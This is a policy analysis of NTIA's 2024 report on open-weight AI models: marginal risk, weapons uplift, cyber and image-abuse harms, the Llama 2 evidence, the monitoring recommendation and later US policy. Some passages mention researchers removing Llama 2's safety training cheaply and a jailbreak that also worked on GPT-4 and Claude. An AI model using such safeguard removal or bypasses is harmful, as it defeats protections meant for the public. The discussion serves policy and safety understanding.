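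The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security concluded that a developer's decision not to give an open model dangerous abilities is "far from final". In early 2024 researchers released Evo, an open model trained on DNA, and less than a month later someone had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of a group of viruses that infect humans. Zuckerberg had told the Senate forum that Meta could make its models safer by choosing their training data. The Evo case suggests that choosing the data protects the public only while the missing data is hard to find or expensive to train on.

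Other commenters argued that researchers did not need fully public weights. RAND, a research organisation, favoured "structured access", in which a developer decides who can use a model and how. It thought this could provide many of the benefits with less risk. That is probably right for safety research at well-known institutions, but structured access is less useful to a small company that wants to build a product without depending on the developer's permission.

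### How NTIA defined marginal risk

NTIA set three conditions for counting a risk or benefit as marginal:

1. It is larger for open dual-use foundation models than for closed ones.
2. It is larger for dual-use foundation models than for other technology, including search engines and smaller AI models.
3. It comes from models that developers have yet to release, and goes beyond what people can do with weights that are already public.

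The agency considered the last condition most relevant to proposals for restricting weights.

Suppose a company plans to release an open model that writes slightly better scam emails than Llama 2. The risk probably meets the first condition, because although a closed model could write the emails too, its developer could suspend the scammer's account. It may not meet the second, because a much smaller model could write almost the same email. It would hardly meet the third, because scammers already have Llama 2.

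The third condition makes sense for a government deciding what to restrict, because blocking a new model does not take away abilities that people have already downloaded. But each release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of models could become dangerous in small steps, none of which looks large enough to stop. NTIA partly guarded against this by warning that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

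This condition also means that NTIA did not judge Meta's decision to release Llama 2 in July 2023, because the model was already part of the baseline by the time the agency reported. To judge the release, NTIA would have had to compare Llama 2 with what people could use on 17 July 2023, such as the leaked LLaMA, Falcon and the closed chatbots.

### What NTIA found

NTIA wrote that no current model, open or closed, offered "uplift" (extra help towards making a weapon) compared with information on the internet. It noted one possible counterexample, Google's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It added that a person who knows how to design a weapon still has to obtain materials and equipment and build it. The agency was more worried about future models, especially any trained on confidential or carefully selected weapons data.

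The agency's statement supports Zuckerberg's reported reply to Tristan Harris that people could already find Llama 2's answer online. It is harder to reconcile with Amodei's testimony that the AI systems of 2023 could supply some knowledge that Google and textbooks could not. The statement is also more confident than the rest of the agency's discussion. In the same section, the agency called the comparison between open models and other sources unclear and warned that earlier tests might not cover every open model.

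On cyberattacks, NTIA thought that open models could help people write malware and fraudulent emails, and that more convincing fraud might be the largest near-term risk. But attackers already had free tools, and some might not bother to change their methods. Defenders could also use the same models to find weaknesses. The agency did not decide whether attackers or defenders gained more.

NTIA's strongest evidence of actual harm was that people were using open image models to make sexually abusive pictures of children and of adults who had not consented. It found that open models increased this risk compared with both closed models and older technology. A company with a closed model can block many such requests, and before these models existed, making a realistic fake took skill and time.

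But the models responsible for the best-documented harm of open weights were too small for the study. The agency treated 10 billion parameters as the minimum for a dual-use foundation model, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 had 860 million. A restriction based on the order's definition would have covered the largest Llama 2 model but not the models responsible for that harm.

NTIA also thought foreign governments could use American open models for military and intelligence work, and could then need less of the computing power that American chip controls were meant to deny them. But foreign developers who build on American models have less need for Chinese ones, which could help the United States set international standards. The agency called the overall effect on military research unknown.

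NTIA doubted that open weights would do much to reduce the largest companies' dominance of advanced AI, because training advanced models still takes enormous amounts of money and computing power. Meta planned to have 350,000 advanced Nvidia processors by the end of 2024, which the agency valued at about $7 billion. By comparison, a proposed national computing resource for researchers would have cost $2.6 billion over six years.

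The agency expected larger benefits for businesses that build products on models, since a start-up using an open model does not have to train its own or worry about losing access. It also warned that a large company could use open release to make its own technology the standard, benefit from other people's unpaid improvements and push out competitors.

Research was one of the clearer benefits of open weights. Academics and non-profits can test them directly, compare methods and check a developer's claims. They still need computing power and often the training data, which Meta did not release with Llama 2. Developers of open models also learn less from users, because they do not see most conversations.

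NTIA thought models were changing too quickly for anyone to tell whether open weights did more good than harm.

### Where NTIA used Llama 2 as evidence

Llama 2 appears in four places in the body of the NTIA report and in several endnotes. The evidence varies a good deal in quality.

NTIA's most serious claim, in its main text, is that Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers download other people's login credentials. In an endnote, it wrote that the model "has already helped" attackers design tools for this. Both statements cite the same ZDNET article about findings by CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, so the stronger wording is not based on stronger evidence. The incident is a plausible example of misuse, but it is weak evidence about marginal risk because NTIA did not establish whether the attackers could have written the tools with another chatbot or none at all.

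The evidence on safeguards is better. NTIA cited an experiment in which Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for less than $200 while preserving its general performance. The experiment makes it easy to believe Harris's claim that his team had quickly and cheaply stripped Llama 2's safeguards, but it does not show that the altered model's instructions for a weapon would have worked.

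The agency also noted that a method for bypassing Llama 2's safeguards worked on GPT-4 and Claude. Open weights can therefore help attackers find weaknesses in closed models, but they can also help researchers find those weaknesses first so that developers can fix them.

On foreign competition, NTIA wrote that leading laboratories had used Llama 2's architecture and training process to build models with similar abilities. It cited a comment by the think tank CNAS about Chinese laboratories, but CNAS had referred to Meta's "Llama models" in general, and NTIA narrowed this to Llama 2. The claim is also weak evidence about the effects of releasing weights, because Meta's technical paper described much of Llama 2's design and training, and a well-funded laboratory could have copied a good deal from the paper alone.

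The main example of a benefit is that Llama 2 helped researchers study reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training on people's judgements that Meta had used for the chat models. This research is difficult with a closed model because outsiders cannot freely retrain it.

NTIA also used Llama 2 to show the limits of classifying models by parameter count. Meta's later Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests, but it was too small to qualify as a dual-use foundation model under the executive order. The agency wrote that the larger Llama 2 "does meet the definition."

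The remark is better evidence that 70 billion parameters was enough than that Llama 2 counted as dangerous under the order. Read literally, it would settle the second point too, but the sentence is about size, and the agency did not examine whether Llama 2 met the condition about dangerous tasks. If it had, it would have had to explain how a model that gave no uplift towards weapons could meet that condition, perhaps by pointing to cybercrime.

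The remaining references to Llama 2 are minor. Stability AI, which develops open models, commented that Llama 2 had rivalled GPT-3.5 about eight months after GPT-3.5's release. Meta thought it was generally impossible to estimate such delays, and mentioned that people got Llama 2 through cloud companies as well as directly. The agency cited a report that Meta would charge the largest cloud companies for Llama 2, as an example of how open release can lead to licensing income.

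### The recommendation

NTIA considered whether the government should restrict open weights, monitor them while preparing to respond, or accept and promote them. It chose monitoring, with a three-step plan and some support for openness. It opposed any restriction at the time but wanted to keep the option of restricting future models.

To collect evidence, the government would encourage audits and disclosure by developers of both open and closed models, and require them where it had the authority. It would do its own research, fund outside research and keep a list of specific risks, with indicators to watch, thresholds for concern and possible responses for each. The agency also wanted criteria for deciding which models should be tested before their weights became public, with the results published where possible. If such a rule had covered Llama 2, the public might have seen the weapons results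 that Meta reported in one sentence.

To evaluate the evidence, officials would compare the indicators with the thresholds. They would also measure what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. They would consider a model's data, uses and tested abilities as well as its size and training compute.

**Act if necessary.** The government would consider intervening when a risk crosses its threshold and the marginal risks "substantially outweigh the marginal benefit". It could limit who receives a model's weights, require a licence before release or forbid publication. It could also leave the model unrestricted and reduce the harm in other ways, such as controlling dangerous materials or improving email filters.

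NTIA included an example about an AI model that helps someone make a weapon. Evaluators would ask how much training a person needed to succeed with the model's help, and how easily that person could get the materials. The agency offered these responses as an illustration, not as proposed policy:

| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
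|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | No action |
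| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | No action | No action |

"Models" means restricting certain kinds of open weights and restricting access to closed models. "Fine-tuning" means imposing security controls on customers who fine-tune closed models with sensitive data.

Under this scheme, a government that learned of Harris's claim would have asked specialists to test an altered Llama 2. They would have determined who could use its answers, what materials those people needed, and whether the model had helped them. This would have been a far better way to resolve Harris's dispute with Zuckerberg than three-minute speeches in a closed room. If the specialists had found that the model gave no extra help, as NTIA's conclusion about current models implies, the government would have had no reason under the scheme to restrict Llama 2.

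### Whether it made sense to wait

The main objection to NTIA's approach is that nobody can recall a model after its release, so the danger from allowing a harmful one may be permanent. A government can later lift a restriction, so if officials delay a harmless model for a year, the public loses a year of its benefits. On this view, a lack of evidence is a reason to delay release. Stuart Russell had similarly told senators that companies should prove their products safe before selling them.

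NTIA conceded part of this when it wrote that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction "might arise only after those AI models, closed or open, have been released". By then, it would be too late to restrict an open model.

The agency answered that a ban would also have drawbacks. Researchers learn about open models by examining them, so a government that banned their publication would know less about what it had banned. This is true, though researchers could learn some of it through structured access. The agency also warned that a ban could push developers abroad and would do nothing about models from other countries.

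If closed models usually gain new abilities before open ones, they give officials advance notice of dangers. Officials can test the closed models and restrict open models before those catch up, rather than discovering a danger only after an open model is released.

This depends on how much notice governments get. The Center for AI Policy told NTIA that open models were about a year and a half behind, while Unlearn.AI, a technology company, put the gap at six months to a year. Stability AI's figure of eight months for Llama 2 falls within that range. Eight months is long enough to test a model, but Congress did not pass a licensing law in the ten months between Blumenthal and Hawley's framework and NTIA's report. A government would need to already have the legal power to act when the warning came, and NTIA did not examine legal authority in detail.

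This approach would also need people to do the testing. NTIA admitted that officials still lacked the means to monitor many of the risks and intervene effectively. Some models also have no closed predecessor from which officials could learn about risks early. Evo was already open when people discovered what they could do with it, and a company could one day openly release the world's most advanced general model.

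Waiting was still sensible for the models available in July 2024, because a restriction could not have recalled Llama 2 and the evidence of severe harm from similar models was weak. For more capable models, the argument for waiting depended on the quality of the monitoring. Without monitoring, the government would run the risks of delay while collecting very little of the evidence that was supposed to justify it.

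### What became of the advice

The government did part of the monitoring. Through its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, the US AI Safety Institute could study closed models for signs of what open models might later do. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. That September, the center published an evaluation comparing open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models, which was close to the kind of comparison NTIA had wanted.

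There is no public sign that the government built the rest of the system, which would have included a list of risks, agreed thresholds and responses prepared in advance. NTIA could recommend such a system but could not order other agencies to build it. Trump revoked the executive order behind the study in January 2025, less than six months after NTIA issued its report.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, a closed model, with stronger protections. The release was the sort of warning NTIA had described. If the commenters' estimates from 2024 still held, an open model might have matched Claude Opus 4 between about November 2025 and November 2026. Officials could have used the time before then to decide whether weights with such abilities should be public. They may have discussed this privately, but they announced no threshold or decision.

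Export policy did not restrict open weights either. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule of January 2025 exempted published weights, so a company might have needed a licence to send a powerful model privately to one customer abroad, but not to post the same model publicly. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. This did not change the policy on open weights, because the rule's new controls on weights applied only to closed models.

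The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 moved from tolerating open weights to promoting them. It described open models as valuable to start-ups, researchers and America's influence abroad. It left developers to decide whether to publish their models and called on the government to create a supportive environment for open ones. It also assigned NTIA to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt them.

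The plan agreed with some of NTIA's advice, which had also included subsidies for open models and more computing power for researchers. But NTIA had paired that support with monitoring and warned that promoting openness "may well exacerbate many of the risks". The Action Plan called for government evaluations of advanced models for national security risks, but it did not adopt NTIA's system of thresholds that could lead to restrictions on weights.

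As of early December 2026, no general federal rule appears to stop an American company from publishing a model's weights. Trump's voluntary review of frontier models comes closest to NTIA's scheme, because its classified tests of cyber abilities amount to an indicator with a threshold.

It is unclear what officials would do if they thought a model was dangerous and the company declined the review and prepared to publish it. The administration might try to stop the release the same way it made Anthropic suspend access to one of its models.
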